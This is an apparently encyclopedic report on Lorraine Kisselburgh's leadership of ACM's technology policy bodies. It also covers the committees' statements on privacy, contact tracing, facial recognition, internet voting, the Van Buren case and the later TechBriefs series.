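# Lorraine Kisselburgh's leadership of ACM technology policy bodies

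## Her route to the chair and the founding of the Council, 2017 to 2019

Lorraine Kisselburgh, a privacy researcher and former Purdue University professor, was the first chair of the Technology Policy Council (the Council) of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) from 2019 to 2021. The ACM is an international society of computing professionals with about 100,000 members, around half of them in the United States. Some members volunteer on committees that advise governments about computing, and the Council has coordinated their work worldwide since September 2019.

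Most of ACM's contact with governments runs through two regional committees. ACM's outline of its policy bodies lists the US Technology Policy Committee (USTPC) as the point of contact for American policymakers and the Europe Technology Policy Committee (Europe TPC) as its counterpart in Europe. Kisselburgh chaired the Council, not USTPC. Stuart Shapiro, of the research organisation MITRE, was still signing letters as USTPC's chair on 2 July 2018, and James Hendler, a computer scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, led the committee from later that year. The two posts are easy to confuse because Hendler succeeded Kisselburgh at the Council on 1 July 2021, according to ACM's *Public Policy* page.

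### The committees before 2019

Until 1 July 2018, USTPC was called the US Public Policy Council, or USACM. Despite the word "Council", it was a national committee with no authority over its European counterpart. An older ACM page describes it as a non-partisan "honest broker" of technical expertise, free of vested interests. Much of its work responded to events in Washington. It wrote comments when agencies asked for them, as the Commerce Department did on its plans for internet-connected devices, and sent letters when Congress called hearings. The European committee produced a white paper on cybersecurity research and education.

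The American committee also took positions unprompted. In January 2017 it issued a Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability, a set of principles for organisations that let algorithms make decisions. The European Commission's scientific advisers cited those principles, along with the European white paper, in a report on cybersecurity policy. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Universal Guidelines for AI* (2023) also lists them in its references and credits them to the committee as a whole. Kisselburgh joined the committee in 2017, but there is no sign that she helped write them.

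These documents do not make clear whose opinions they carry. The committee's letters open by mentioning the ACM's 100,000 members. Yet ACM's *Computing Professionals Release Letter to US Congress on Facebook Data Compromises* (2018) warns in small print that the committee's statements "do not necessarily represent the views of the Association". A few lines earlier, the same press notice attributes the call for Congress to act to "ACM", so a busy legislator could understandably miss the distinction.

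### From information technology to privacy and ethics

Kisselburgh worked in information technology for about twenty years before she became an academic. CERIAS's *Lorraine Kisselburgh*, a profile from Purdue's centre for information security research, lists work as a programmer, analyst and administrator of systems and services. EPIC's *Lorraine Kisselburgh* describes her as chief information officer of a large college for all of that time, but she probably held several jobs and was chief information officer only in the last of them. She earned her doctorate at Purdue in 2008 with a dissertation on the social structure of privacy, then joined the communication department as an assistant professor. Her research covered location data, what people disclose on social networks, and how attitudes to privacy differ between generations and cultures. With National Science Foundation funding, she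 also built a framework for teaching ethical reasoning to science and engineering researchers, according to AIWS's *Dr. Lorraine Kisselburgh*.

Her early work for the ACM also dealt with privacy and ethics. The ACM's list of her posts begins with a term as member-at-large of USTPC in 2017 and 2018. In the same period she sat on the task force that revised the ACM Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct, which sets the standard of behaviour for members and had last changed in 1992. The ethics committee planned several rounds of drafting and public comment before the ACM's governing body voted on the text, according to Communications of the ACM at the start of the revision. The booklet that the ACM (2018) published with the finished Code lists an executive committee of seven under Don Gotterbarn and a project task force of nineteen that included Kisselburgh, but it doesn't attribute any particular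 clause to her.

Several clauses of the new Code are relevant to what she did next. Principle 2.5 gives computing professionals a special responsibility to provide "objective, credible evaluations and testimony" to employers, users and the public, which comes close to a duty to give policy advice. Under Principle 3.7, new in this edition, leaders of organisations whose systems become part of society's infrastructure should be good stewards of those systems. The Code also calls for giving the less advantaged more attention and priority when the interests of groups conflict. It offers no procedure for applying these principles, and Gotterbarn said in the ACM's announcement that it was never meant as "an algorithm for solving ethical problems". Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* described the Code as more detailed than the rules of the IEEE, another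 large technical society, but thin on questions such as how a company should respond when people use its network to spread "fake news".

### The Facebook statement of July 2018

USTPC soon had an occasion to use the Code. In March 2018 Facebook admitted that its users' data had reached Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, had gathered the data through a personality quiz app. About 270,000 people took the quiz, but the app could also read their friends' data, and Facebook eventually estimated that up to 87 million people were affected.

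The committee's first response was cautious. On 9 April, Shapiro wrote to senators asking them to "comprehensively revisit" whether existing definitions of consent, enforcement powers and penalties could protect the public. The Computing Research Association's *In Advance of Facebook Testimony, ACM’s US Public Policy Committee Raises Issues* (2018) reproduces the letter in full. On 2 July, Shapiro wrote again to say that the April advice had been "too conservative to fully serve the public interest". The new letter came with a long statement urging Congress to pass a comprehensive privacy law.

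The US Senate's record of the hearing includes both letters and the statement, and lists Kisselburgh and Brian Dean, of the security company Secureworks, as the statement's principal authors. An ACM press release (2018) calls her the lead author. Ten others contributed, including Shapiro, the chair of the European committee, and Marc Rotenberg, president of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group in Washington. The Senate record gives her title as chair of the committee's "Ethics Working Group", while EPIC describes her as chair of a "Facebook and Data Privacy working group". The group may have changed its name, or there may have been two. The July statement is the only known product that fits either description, and it is the best evidence of what she argued before she became chair.

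Kisselburgh and Dean began by distinguishing social media from a bank or a shop. People on Facebook share as if among friends, so they underestimate the risk, while the platform passes their data to app developers, advertisers and device makers. One person's choice also exposes others. The quiz-takers' friends had not agreed to anything, so informing the quiz-takers better would not have solved the problem. In the press release, Kisselburgh added that the data sharing that lets websites and apps work together smoothly also makes the data hard to secure.

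They therefore wanted to keep consent but make it "granular", with a separate decision for each kind of data, audience and use, and to keep sharing switched off until the user turned it on. They cited research in which such opt-in defaults matched users' preferences better than opt-out ones. They also disputed a claim that Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had made to Congress in April, that users own and have complete control over everything they share. They replied that this was true of posts and comments, but not of what Facebook derives from behaviour, such as patterns of likes and friendships, or what it obtains from data brokers.

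From this they drew nine goals for legislation:

- limits on collecting and keeping personal data
- simpler consent and more control for users
- transparency about where data goes
- clear terms of data ownership
- security in proportion to risk
- rules for retention and disposal
- oversight of outside developers
- access for legitimate research
- measurement of companies against ethical standards, including the ACM Code

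One recommendation, that platforms use pictures to show users how their data travels, is based on her own research. In a 2011 paper, she and two colleagues examined how seeing their audience affects what people disclose.

The pages on ethics are much blunter than the April letter. Kisselburgh and Dean went through the Code principle by principle, called Facebook's failure to assess its risks "fundamentally negligent", and described social media as "effectively public utilities". They also invoked the Code's newly added stewardship clause. Their fairly aggressive argument may surprise readers who expect neutral technical briefing from the ACM. It did not quickly persuade Congress. In April 2025 a House committee was still collecting views on how to design a comprehensive privacy law, and the Center for American Progress (2025) was among the respondents.

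### The residency at EPIC and the "University Guidelines"

Kisselburgh was also EPIC's Scholar in Residence in 2018. According to the AIWS biography, she helped develop the "University Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence" there, and the speakers' page for the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Universal Guidelines for AI* event repeats the phrase. "University" is almost certainly a mistake for "Universal". The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) dates from 23 October of that year, EPIC campaigned for the guidelines, and she is listed among those who endorsed them in 2018.

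The guidelines' twelve principles set out rights for individuals and obligations for the institutions that use AI. They include a right to know the basis of an adverse automated decision, a ban on secret profiling, a ban on governments giving each citizen a single all-purpose score, and a duty to shut down a system that people can no longer control. It is unclear how much of the text is Kisselburgh's, since "helped develop" could describe a large or small contribution. Hendler and Michael Zimmer, who would later join the Council, also endorsed the guidelines. The ACM is not among the endorsing organisations, but earlier in 2018 it had joined EPIC and other scientific societies in petitioning the White House to seek public comment on AI policy (EPIC, 2018).

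### The announcement of September 2019

The ACM announced the Council on 20 September 2019. Clarkson University reprinted the announcement in *Clarkson Professor Jeanna Matthews Named to Newly Formed Global Technology Policy Council* (2019). Cherri Pancake, then the ACM's president, gave as the main reason that the large technology companies operate everywhere, so online privacy, data breaches and algorithmic bias "go beyond national borders". She said a society with members in 190 countries should be able to address these problems on the same scale.

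| Founding member | Employer | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Lorraine Kisselburgh | Purdue University | Chair |
| Michel Beaudouin-Lafon | Université Paris-Sud | Vice chair |
| Vinton Cerf | Google | Member |
| Lorrie Cranor | Carnegie Mellon University | Member |
| Oliver Grau | Intel | Chair of Europe TPC |
| James Hendler | Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute | Chair of USTPC |
| Jeanna Matthews | Clarkson University | Member |
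| Máire O'Neill | Queen's University Belfast | Member |
| Latanya Sweeney | Harvard University | Member |
| Michael Zimmer | Marquette University | Chair of the TechBriefs committee |

According to CERIAS's *Lorraine Kisselburgh Named as Chair of New ACM Technology Policy Council* (2020), the Council would set the agenda for global initiatives and coordinate the regional committees. It would also publish a series of short bulletins called TechBriefs. USTPC and Europe TPC would continue to deal with their own governments "under the auspices" of the Council, a phrase that does not specify who approves policy statements. Most of the specialist knowledge stayed in the regional committees. An ACM roster of USTPC from Hendler's time as its chair lists eight subject areas with their own subcommittees, including voting and accessibility, and gives the European chair a seat on the committee. European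 colleagues had also already advised on the Facebook statement. The Council gave this transatlantic cooperation a permanent place, with both regional chairs taking part.

Kisselburgh makes a three-sentence case for the Council in the announcement. She says that governments everywhere are "grappling" with how to govern technology, that the technologies are complex enough to demand expertise, and that the ACM has "a deep bench of technical expertise" with which to inform policy, nationally and globally. By her argument, policy will be better informed if the ACM supplies the expertise that governments lack.

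It is easy to believe that governments lacked technical expertise. Ashkan Soltani, a former technologist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which was responsible for policing Facebook's privacy promises, told the Senate hearing on Cambridge Analytica that he had been only the second technologist the agency hired. The research office he later set up there had about six people, so the FTC could clearly have used outside help.

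It is less clear who should choose the Council's members. The ACM chose them, and the announcement gives no criteria. Judging by their employers or committee posts, all ten came from the United States or Europe, which is narrow for a body with a worldwide remit. Two worked for companies with a direct stake in technology regulation. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *AI Expert James Hendler Named to Association for Computing Machinery Technology Policy* (2019) presented this as a mark of distinction. None of this shows that the Council's advice would be skewed, but the breadth of its expertise depends on how its members are selected.

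Experts also disagree with each other, and Kisselburgh did not say in her remarks what the ACM should do when that happens. The Facebook statement had recommended an auditable process to confirm that companies delete data on request, including copies they have passed on. At the hearing two weeks earlier, Kogan had called the faith in audits "a little ridiculous". He said audits would catch honest companies' mistakes, but a dishonest developer could keep a copy on a hard drive under the mattress. Kogan had a stake in the issue, but Soltani, who was in a better position to judge, also thought it unreasonable to expect anyone to retrieve data once it had been shared. A legislator who read only the committee's statement would not have learned of this dispute, because the statement was issued on behalf of the whole committee and includes no dissent.

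Some questions would remain even if every expert agreed. John Battelle, a media entrepreneur at the same hearing, warned that European-style privacy rules burden small companies most and so entrench the large ones. Engineers and economists can estimate that effect, but they aren't trained to judge how much privacy would justify it. Kisselburgh and Dean had called for protection "without materially limiting innovation", which assumes that the conflict between privacy and innovation can be kept small. When it can't, the Code's preference for the less advantaged gives ACM members some guidance, but legislators are free to rank the competing interests differently.

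## Policy statements and dealings with governments during her term, 2019 to 2021

While Kisselburgh chaired the Council, USTPC and Europe TPC each issued statements, consultation responses and court filings under their own names. How much of this work can be credited to her, or even to the ACM, depends partly on how these documents were produced.

### How a policy document is made

ACM's *US Technology Policy Committee Operating Procedures* (2025) gives the fullest description of how the committee (USTPC) produces statements, though it dates from more than three years after Kisselburgh left the chair. A subcommittee, such as the one for privacy or voting, drafts the text, and the rest of USTPC reviews and comments on it. USTPC's executive committee and ACM management must then both approve it. The executive committee has five appointed members: the chair, the vice chair, the previous chair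 and two members-at-large. Any ACM member in good standing can join a subcommittee with the chair's approval, but these general members have no vote.

The 2025 rules are only a rough guide to earlier years, and practice in 2020 may have differed in detail. The *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report of the ACM U.S. Technology Policy Committee* (Medsker, 2024), also written after Kisselburgh's term, described an executive group of seven and a larger "Secretariat" that together determined formal positions. That structure had changed by January 2025.

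The 2025 procedures also give the Council's chair an ex officio seat (one that comes with another post) on USTPC's executive committee. Kisselburgh may not have had one. A leadership list that ACM published when Hendler chaired USTPC includes the European chair and ACM's chief executive as ex officio members, but not the Council's chair. An ACM roster does list her as an ex officio member of Europe TPC. Neither list suggests that she could approve or veto a statement alone.

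### Whom a statement speaks for

Medsker's report repeats USTPC's 2018 warning that its positions are not necessarily the ACM's. The committee had just over 130 members in 2021, about one for every 770 ACM members, so even a unanimous committee could not tell a legislator what most computing professionals think.

AIWS's *Dr. Lorraine Kisselburgh, a leader of Technology Policy of ACM* describes the society's policy activities as "drawing on 100,000 computer scientists and professional members". The committees can recruit experts from the whole membership, but this does not mean that 100,000 people endorsed the committees' statements. ACM has consulted its members on that scale at least once, for the 2018 Code of Ethics, and the consultation took three years, according to ACM's *Key Issues and Resources*. A committee that wants to advise on a pandemic or meet a court deadline can't wait that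 long, so it makes sense to let it issue statements in its own name.

Management must approve statements before publication, so the ACM can block a statement that it doesn't have to adopt as its own. This makes it slightly less clear whose position a statement represents. Approval presumably means that management doesn't object to publication.

### Contact tracing and the European consultations

In spring 2020 several European governments were considering smartphone apps that would warn people who had been near someone with COVID-19. Europe TPC responded on 5 May with ACM's *Statement on Essential Principles and Practices for COVID-19 Contact Tracing Applications*, which was addressed to policymakers and the public.

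The apps used Bluetooth, a short-range radio link, to let nearby phones exchange identifiers and record their contacts. Under DP-3T, a decentralised protocol, a server broadcast the identifier of an infected person's phone, and every other phone checked its own record for a match. Under ROBERT, a centralised protocol, the infected person's phone uploaded its list of contacts, and the server arranged the warnings.

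Europe TPC found that all the proposed systems were highly vulnerable to attack and could not fully protect anonymity. Bluetooth can't detect a wall between two phones, so the committee expected many false alarms. It added that an app would catch a significant share of contacts only if millions of people trusted it enough to install it.

Despite these doubts, the committee took "no position as to whether or when" governments should deploy the apps. It said its role was to provide technical information so that policymakers could weigh the risks, costs and benefits. It did set conditions for any government that went ahead:

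- Users should be able to choose whether to activate the app, and developers should publish its source code.
- An independent committee of technical, legal and social science experts should oversee it.
- The law should forbid any use of the system beyond fighting COVID-19.
- Governments should switch it off when the pandemic ended, or earlier if it proved ineffective.

The opt-in rule resembles the one Kisselburgh and Dean had proposed for Facebook, but she is not among the eight people credited with the text. Its principal authors were Michel Beaudouin-Lafon (her vice chair at the Council), Enrico Nardelli and Gerhard Schimpf. Computer Weekly covered the principles, but there is no evidence that any government changed its plans because of them.

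Europe TPC also responded to the European Commission's white paper on AI, which preceded the proposed AI Act. According to ACM, the committee filled out a questionnaire rating the importance of priorities such as skills and training, public-private partnerships and finance for startups. It would be hard to trace any part of the proposed Act to one respondent's ratings.

The two committees issued shorter documents on narrower subjects as well, which ACM's European page and ACM's general policy page summarise.

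| Issued by | Addressed to | Main points |
|---|---|---|
| Europe TPC | European Commission | Support for the Green Deal, with an emphasis on energy efficiency in computing |
| Europe TPC | UK government | Open datasets in the National Data Strategy, with expert review and consultation of marginalised communities |
| Europe TPC | European Parliament's civil liberties committee | Protection against anyone inferring other health data from a person's COVID-19 vaccination status |
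| USTPC | Designers, hosts and users of virtual meetings | Eight principles for privacy and security |

### The call to suspend facial recognition

On 30 June 2020 USTPC took a stronger position on facial recognition than Europe TPC had taken on contact tracing. It called on governments and private organisations to immediately suspend uses "known or reasonably foreseeable to be prejudicial to established human and legal rights" (ACM, 2020).

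This wording covers current and future uses, and an operator could not excuse a harm that it should have foreseen. But it doesn't apply to uses that don't threaten people's rights, which probably include unlocking your own phone. A release from Hendler's university, published on Newswise, omitted this limit and described the statement as calling for "a moratorium on the private and governmental use of facial recognition".

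The technical case was mainly about errors. Facial recognition software reports a match when a face is similar enough to a stored image, and sometimes it picks the wrong person. If it does so more often for one ethnic group, people in that group will face more false accusations, even when the average error rate is low. USTPC concluded that rigorous evaluations "too often" showed clear bias by ethnicity, race and gender. *USTPC in the News* (2020), a post by ACM's special interest group on AI (SIGAI), quotes the committee's warning that the consequences can go "well beyond inconvenience to profound injury". The committee also objected that governments and companies had adopted the technology before it was regulated, according to AIhub's *ACM statement on facial recognition technology* (2020).

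Before the suspended uses could resume, the technology would have to become more reliable and be adequately regulated. USTPC grouped its principles under accuracy, transparency, governance, risk management and accountability, and offered them as a basis for future standards and laws. Better accuracy would not have been enough, because the committee also counted privacy among the rights at risk, and a system that never misidentified anyone would be even more effective at tracking people.

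USTPC described its own work as "entirely non-partisan and apolitical". Its call for suspension was non-partisan, since it favoured no party, but it is harder to describe as apolitical. Engineers can measure how error rates differ between groups, but not whether those errors outweigh the benefit of crimes that police might solve with the technology. The committee treated the two questions as one when it called the bias "scientifically and socially unacceptable".

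Explaining the committee's reasoning in the ACM's announcement, Hendler said facial recognition had "many benign uses and a bright future" but was not yet "reliably unbiased enough" to use when people's lives, livelihoods or liberty were at stake. He therefore wanted a pause until there were proper controls. His argument depends on some agreement about how much error is tolerable, which did not exist. The committee had a better defence in its reference to "established" rights, because it could say it was applying values the law already recognised. But courts and legislators often have to balance those rights against public safety.

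Europe TPC had also found contact tracing apps unproven, but it left the decision to governments. The apps were mostly still proposals, and under Europe TPC's conditions nobody would have to use one. Facial recognition, however, was already in use, often on people who had not agreed to it, so a neutral description of its flaws would have left them exposed. This is a good reason for USTPC to have gone further, though it is moral as well as technical.

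The statement had little visible effect on policy. Biometric Update's *ACM's U.S. Policy Committee pushes for facial recognition suspension* reported it alongside a ban on the use of facial recognition by Boston's city agencies, but councillors had approved that ban the week before. Federal agencies were still using the technology in 2024, when the US Commission on Civil Rights called for better safeguards, according to Biometric Update's *US needs facial recognition legislation, NIST guidance to protect civil rights*. The Council returned to the subject in a 2022 TechBrief. AIWS's biography of Kisselburgh mentions the 2020 principles as the ACM's work, and no source names her as an author.

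### Internet voting

USTPC also joined an open letter asking every state governor and election director not to use internet voting or voting apps in the 2020 elections. The American Association for the Advancement of Science provided the supporting analysis, which found internet voting insecure.

This advice is easier to defend as technical, because people widely agree that an election should count votes correctly, and computer scientists are well qualified to judge whether an attacker could alter them. The committee also had long experience with the subject. Barbara Simons, a former ACM president who had founded the committee's predecessor, co-chaired its voting subcommittee and led a special committee on election security for the US Election Assistance Commission. ACM does not report whether any state changed its plans in response to the letter.

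### The brief in *Van Buren v. United States*

The Supreme Court case is a better test of influence because the Court published its reasons. Nathan Van Buren, a police officer, took money to look up licence plate information in a department database. A court convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 anti-hacking law that also covers anyone who "exceeds authorized access" to a computer. The Supreme Court had to decide whether someone allowed to see information breaks this law by looking at it for an improper purpose.

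USTPC filed an amicus brief in support of neither party on 8 July 2020, with Andrew Grosso, chair of its law subcommittee, as lead lawyer. The committee argued that courts must read criminal laws narrowly and resolve doubts in the defendant's favour, a principle called the rule of lenity. Because the Act doesn't mention a user's purpose, the committee argued that judges should not add a requirement about it. Otherwise, companies could in effect write criminal law through their terms of service.

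The technical argument concerned public websites. When someone opens a web page, their browser requests a copy from a server, which sends it. The committee reasoned that anyone who publishes a page this way has authorised the whole world to read it. It wanted the same rule for scraping, the automated collection of web data. To show why scraping matters, it listed twenty pieces of research, including a dashboard of COVID-19 cases and an audit of discrimination in online housing advertisements. It added that other laws would still cover misuse such as stealing trade secrets or getting around a password.

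On 3 June 2021 the Court ruled for Van Buren by six votes to three. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains that using permitted access to information for an unauthorised purpose does not violate the Act. To violate it, a person has to enter a part of the computer that is off limits to them. USTPC had proposed almost the same reading, and Newswise later called its brief "successful".

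Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion does not cite USTPC's brief. According to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*, she made five citations to the work of Orin Kerr, a law professor who had filed his own brief. She also found the law's text clear enough to decide the case without the rule of lenity. American Antitrust Institute's *Supreme Court Adopts Narrow Reading of Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* describes how several other groups had also argued for a narrow reading. Judges can learn from briefs they don't cite, so USTPC may have had some influence, but its agreement with the result is only weak evidence that it did.

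The Court also stopped short of adopting the "bright line" rule USTPC wanted, under which collecting public information could never violate this part of the Act, whatever a website's terms of service said. The database in Van Buren's case was not public, and Barrett left open whether only technical barriers count as limits on access or whether contracts and policies can count too. The ruling helped researchers who scrape websites, but it did not give them the certainty USTPC had sought.

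The brief is also the clearest sign of Kisselburgh's own views from her time as chair. Its appendix lists her, as chair of the Council, among 31 committee members. This suggests that she supported the argument, though not that she wrote any of it. According to a footnote, the members' views did not necessarily represent those of other organisations they were associated with. She took up the subject again in May 2022, after her term, on a USTPC panel about the law on scraping.

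### Her public appearances as chair

Few of Kisselburgh's own talks or papers as chair are documented. The best documented is a plan for a town hall at CHI 2020, a major conference on human-computer interaction planned for Honolulu in late April 2020. *HCI Ethics, Privacy, Accessibility, and the Environment* (Kisselburgh, Beaudouin-Lafon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that Council members introduce four subjects: ethics in different parts of the world, privacy when people interact with AI, accessible design, and the environmental impact of interactive technology. The panel would ask an opening question, and the audience would then submit and rank others. Participants would receive a summary afterwards.

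The format would have given researchers outside the policy committees a chance to influence the agenda, but the session probably never took place. CHI 2020 (2020) announced that the organisers had cancelled the conference in Hawaii and decided against a virtual one. Panels could still meet online without the organisers' support, but there is no record that this one did.

Kisselburgh joined a podcast panel on bias in algorithms with Alan Butler, senior counsel at EPIC. EPIC introduces her as the Council's chair and describes the topic as the legal and technical frameworks needed to address bias, but it doesn't summarise what she said. In March 2021 the Council and the ACM's diversity council sponsored a screening and discussion of *Coded Bias*, a documentary about unfair algorithms. It is unclear whether she spoke at the event.

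### The handover in July 2021

Jeremy Epstein of the National Science Foundation succeeded Hendler as chair of USTPC on the day Hendler took over the Council. The ACM's August roster lists Hendler as the Council's chair, but its list for Europe TPC still has Kisselburgh in that post and Hendler as chair of USTPC. The ACM had evidently not updated that list.

Only three of the Council's ten founding members remained by then: Hendler, Beaudouin-Lafon and Jeanna Matthews. The new members included Virgilio Almeida from Brazil and P J Narayanan from India, which made the Council less exclusively American and European. It is unclear whether they joined under Kisselburgh or Hendler.

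Europe TPC submitted its comments on the proposed AI Act on 5 August 2021, five weeks after Kisselburgh handed over as chair of the Council. Its members may have started work on them during her term, but Chris Hankin of Imperial College London chaired the committee.

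## TechBriefs and the Council's work after her term, 2021 to 2026

When Kisselburgh handed over to Hendler in July 2021, the Council still hadn't published the series it had promised at its founding. In the 2019 announcement, which Clarkson University reprinted, ACM listed short "bimonthly" technical bulletins, presumably one every two months, among the Council's first initiatives. They would summarise new technologies and research for policymakers, the media and the public, and give a nonpartisan explanation of the policy implications. The first TechBrief came out on 29 October 2021, 25 months after the announcement.

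ACM gave no reason for the delay when it launched the series. The TechBriefs committee had changed chairs in the meantime, but there is no evidence that this slowed the work. Michael Zimmer was chair in September 2019, and ACM lists Stuart Shapiro, the former USTPC chair, in the post from 2020. The series also never reached its planned pace. By mid-July 2024 the committee had published eleven issues, about one every three months, and was calling the schedule quarterly.

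Kisselburgh chaired the Council when it planned the series, and she sat on the TechBriefs committee from 2020 to 2023, according to ACM. The first seven issues came out before July 2023, so she may have commented on several of them. ACM's list of her positions doesn't connect her with any particular issue.

### How the committee makes a TechBrief

In its annual report for the year to June 2024, the committee describes how it produces TechBriefs (ACM, 2024). It runs a survey every two years to find topics, and matches each topic with an author and expert reviewers. Authors follow detailed written guidance. That year a contract editor began working with them early in the drafting, which left less for the committee's volunteers and ACM's policy director to fix later. The committee decides by consensus, and layout specialists prepare the finished text.

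The committee had eight voting members that year, including a representative of each regional committee, the Council's vice chair and an adviser on publishing. The Council's chair, the policy director and a marketing manager took part without a vote. Authors need not belong to the committee, but they may already be involved in ACM's policy work. Bran Knowles of Lancaster University, the lead author of the first issue, was already in Europe TPC's climate change working group in 2021, according to ACM's roster, and had joined the TechBriefs committee by 2023.

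Every issue has the same short format, with an introduction to the technology, key statistics headed "By the Numbers" and a list of policy implications. The issue on facial recognition is four pages long. Public relations firms advised the committee to make the bulletins more dynamic and visually appealing, but the committee was reluctant to cut much of the already short text. It considered replacing some of the statistics with graphics.

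### Computing and climate change

The first TechBrief appeared two days before COP26, the United Nations climate conference in Glasgow. Most analysts then estimated that information and communication technology caused between 1.8% and 3.9% of global carbon emissions, roughly the same share as aviation, according to Science|Business' *ACM Technology Policy Council releases TechBrief on computing and carbon emissions* (2021). Data centres' share of the world's electricity had doubled in ten years, and the computing resources needed for AI had grown an estimated 300,000 times between 2012 and 2018. Energy use will have grown much less, because newer chips do more work per unit of electricity. These figures date from 2021, before the boom in generative AI, and are not current.

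ACM's announcement also cited research suggesting that computing could account for a third of global emissions by 2050 if it failed to cut its emissions as fast as other sectors. Some of the increase in computing's share would come from other sectors' cuts, which would shrink the total.

Much of the 1.8% to 3.9% range reflects differences in what analysts count rather than a margin of error. *Our House Is On Fire*, an essay Knowles, Widdicks and colleagues wrote a week later, explained that the estimate rises to about 3.9% if it covers the full supply chain and life cycle of the equipment. Many estimates also leave out cryptocurrencies and the computers built into other products. A car's navigation system, for example, could count towards either computing or transport.

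Knowles and colleagues thought it safer to assume that the higher estimates were right, especially because the planet had warmed faster than expected. This is a reasonable argument for caution, but fast warming is not evidence that computing causes more of it. Their better argument was that computing would need drastic cuts at either end of the range. Publishing the range at least let policymakers see that analysts disagreed.

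ACM summarises the policy conclusions in its list of TechBriefs:

- Analysts should measure all of the sector's emissions, so that governments can tell whether it is meeting its targets.
- The sector should combine gains in efficiency with deep cuts in its demand for energy.
- Governments need coordinated, clear and enforceable policies and laws to reduce its emissions.

The call to cut demand responds to what economists call the rebound effect. When storing photographs becomes cheaper, people store more of them, and the extra use can cancel the saving. Knowles and colleagues noted that computing's footprint had grown steadily over fifty years even though the energy needed to store or transmit data had fallen sharply.

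According to ACM's press release, the series aims to "inform rather than advocate for specific policies". In the same release, Knowles says "we also advocate for" enforceable government action. Her statement doesn't clearly contradict the aim, which rules out only *specific* policies, because the TechBrief's conclusions don't choose between, say, a carbon tax and a legal limit on emissions. Knowles and colleagues were more specific in their own essay. They proposed a carbon price at the point where companies extract fossil fuels, urged the computing industry to lobby for a limit on carbon, and suggested making fewer devices and storing less data. ACM's summary of the TechBrief includes none of these proposals, so the aim of avoiding specific policies may have had some effect.

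Even so, governments make a political choice when they either force an industry to cut its emissions or rely on voluntary pledges, and the TechBrief favours compulsion. Knowles and colleagues wrote that it was partly a response to climate strategies that invested in digital technology for unproven benefits and ignored its carbon emissions. Officials who had backed such a strategy could learn a lot from the TechBrief, but they would be right to see it as an argument against that strategy. Hendler hoped that the COP26 delegates would find it "both alarming and immediately useful".

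### Facial recognition in 2020 and 2022

The second TechBrief, released in February 2022, covered facial recognition, which was also the subject of USTPC's 2020 statement. In the ACM announcement reproduced in Price's *A New ACM TechBrief Spotlights Privacy, Ethics Problems with Facial Recognition Technology* (2022), Hendler said the new document "complements" the earlier statement. Both are based on evidence that the software's errors affect minorities more, but their recommendations differ.

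In 2020, USTPC had wanted a suspension of uses that threatened people's rights until the technology was reliable and properly regulated. ACM's summary of the TechBrief recommends careful, continuing governance and doesn't mention a suspension. Hendler wanted regulation before the technology spread any further. The TechBrief also proposed a presumption that facial recognition systems "should be considered biased absent evidence to the contrary", according to Biometric Update's *ACM public briefing emphasizes facial recognition risks, SIA argues for responsible policy*. This puts the burden of proof on whoever sells or uses a system. The presumption covers more systems than the suspension would have, but it is less strict, because an operator could keep using a suspect system while looking for the evidence.

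Biometric Update saw nothing very controversial in the TechBrief's opening positions, including its view that facial recognition software is not trustworthy enough to replace human identification in many high-stakes situations. But it called several later claims contentious, among them that companies and governments were increasingly deciding that the only responsible course was not to use the technology at all. The TechBrief supported this claim with a map by Fight for the Future, a group that campaigns against facial recognition, but also reported that government use and the overall market were growing. Its statistics section counted more than 80 million Americans, nearly a quarter of the population, in places that had banned or heavily restricted the technology. That is a substantial number, but about three quarters of Americans lived in places that had not done so, and a four-page bulletin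 meant to inform should have included that qualification.

The Security Industry Association, which represents companies that sell such systems, made the opposite case in a letter to congressional leaders, arguing that buyers could avoid biased software by checking test results from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency. The association has a commercial interest, but good test results could overturn the TechBrief's presumption of bias. The two sides disagree more deeply about what accuracy proves. The TechBrief says high performance does not show that a system is trustworthy or that its operator is using it responsibly. That seems right, since an accuracy test can't show whether the police had good reason to scan a crowd.

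### The other issues to 2024

ACM's list summarises nine more TechBriefs published by July 2024. They vary considerably in how far they go towards recommending policy.

| Subject | Published | Main point |
|---|---|---|
| Smart cities | 2022 | Cities need to protect privacy and security throughout a system's life, and be fair to visitors as well as residents |
| Quantum computing and simulation | 2022–23 | Governments and companies should proceed with both caution and confidence |
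| Election security | 2022–23 | Risk-limiting audits work out how many randomly chosen ballots officials must check by hand to confirm a count |
| Safer algorithmic systems | 2022–23 | Safety should be a high priority for research and policy |
| The data trust deficit | 2022–23 | People who understand data systems better often trust them less |
| Generative AI | Summer 2023 | Large-scale risks require a rapid international response and regulation from design to deployment |
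| Trusted AI | Autumn 2023 | Someone should test whether measures meant to build trust in AI actually do so |
| Automated vehicles | Winter 2024 | Regulators should not assume that fully automated vehicles will reduce injuries and deaths |
| Data privacy protection | July 2024 | Powerful computers can piece together private lives from public information |

The TechBrief on trust in data systems comes closest to the original aim. A government of any political leaning that planned to win public confidence by teaching people about data would want to know that the lessons might reduce it instead. The generative AI TechBrief is much closer to a policy statement because it recommends regulation at every stage of a product's life.

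When Hendler became chair, he hoped for papers on AI, autonomous vehicles, social media, data sharing and privacy, and wanted to address problems in emerging economies, according to Newswise. The series covered AI, vehicles and privacy within three years, but none of the eleven issues was mainly about social media. ACM named encryption as a possible topic in October 2021, and it was still only a possible topic in 2024.

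### Who reads them, and who writes them

Readers had downloaded TechBriefs more than 61,000 times by the end of June 2024, according to ACM. Ten issues were out by then, for an average of about 6,000 downloads each. That is respectable for a technical bulletin, but the total doesn't separate policy advisers from students, and one person can download several issues. Many of the readers may well have been ACM members.

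The committee evidently wanted more readers in government. Its plans for the following year included finding better ways to reach policymakers' staff and responding more closely to their priorities. It also hoped the series would establish ACM and its experts as "authoritative, objective, trustworthy, and reliable apolitical sources". Downloads are a poor measure of that reputation. Citations by legislators or requests for the authors' advice would be better evidence, but ACM reports none.

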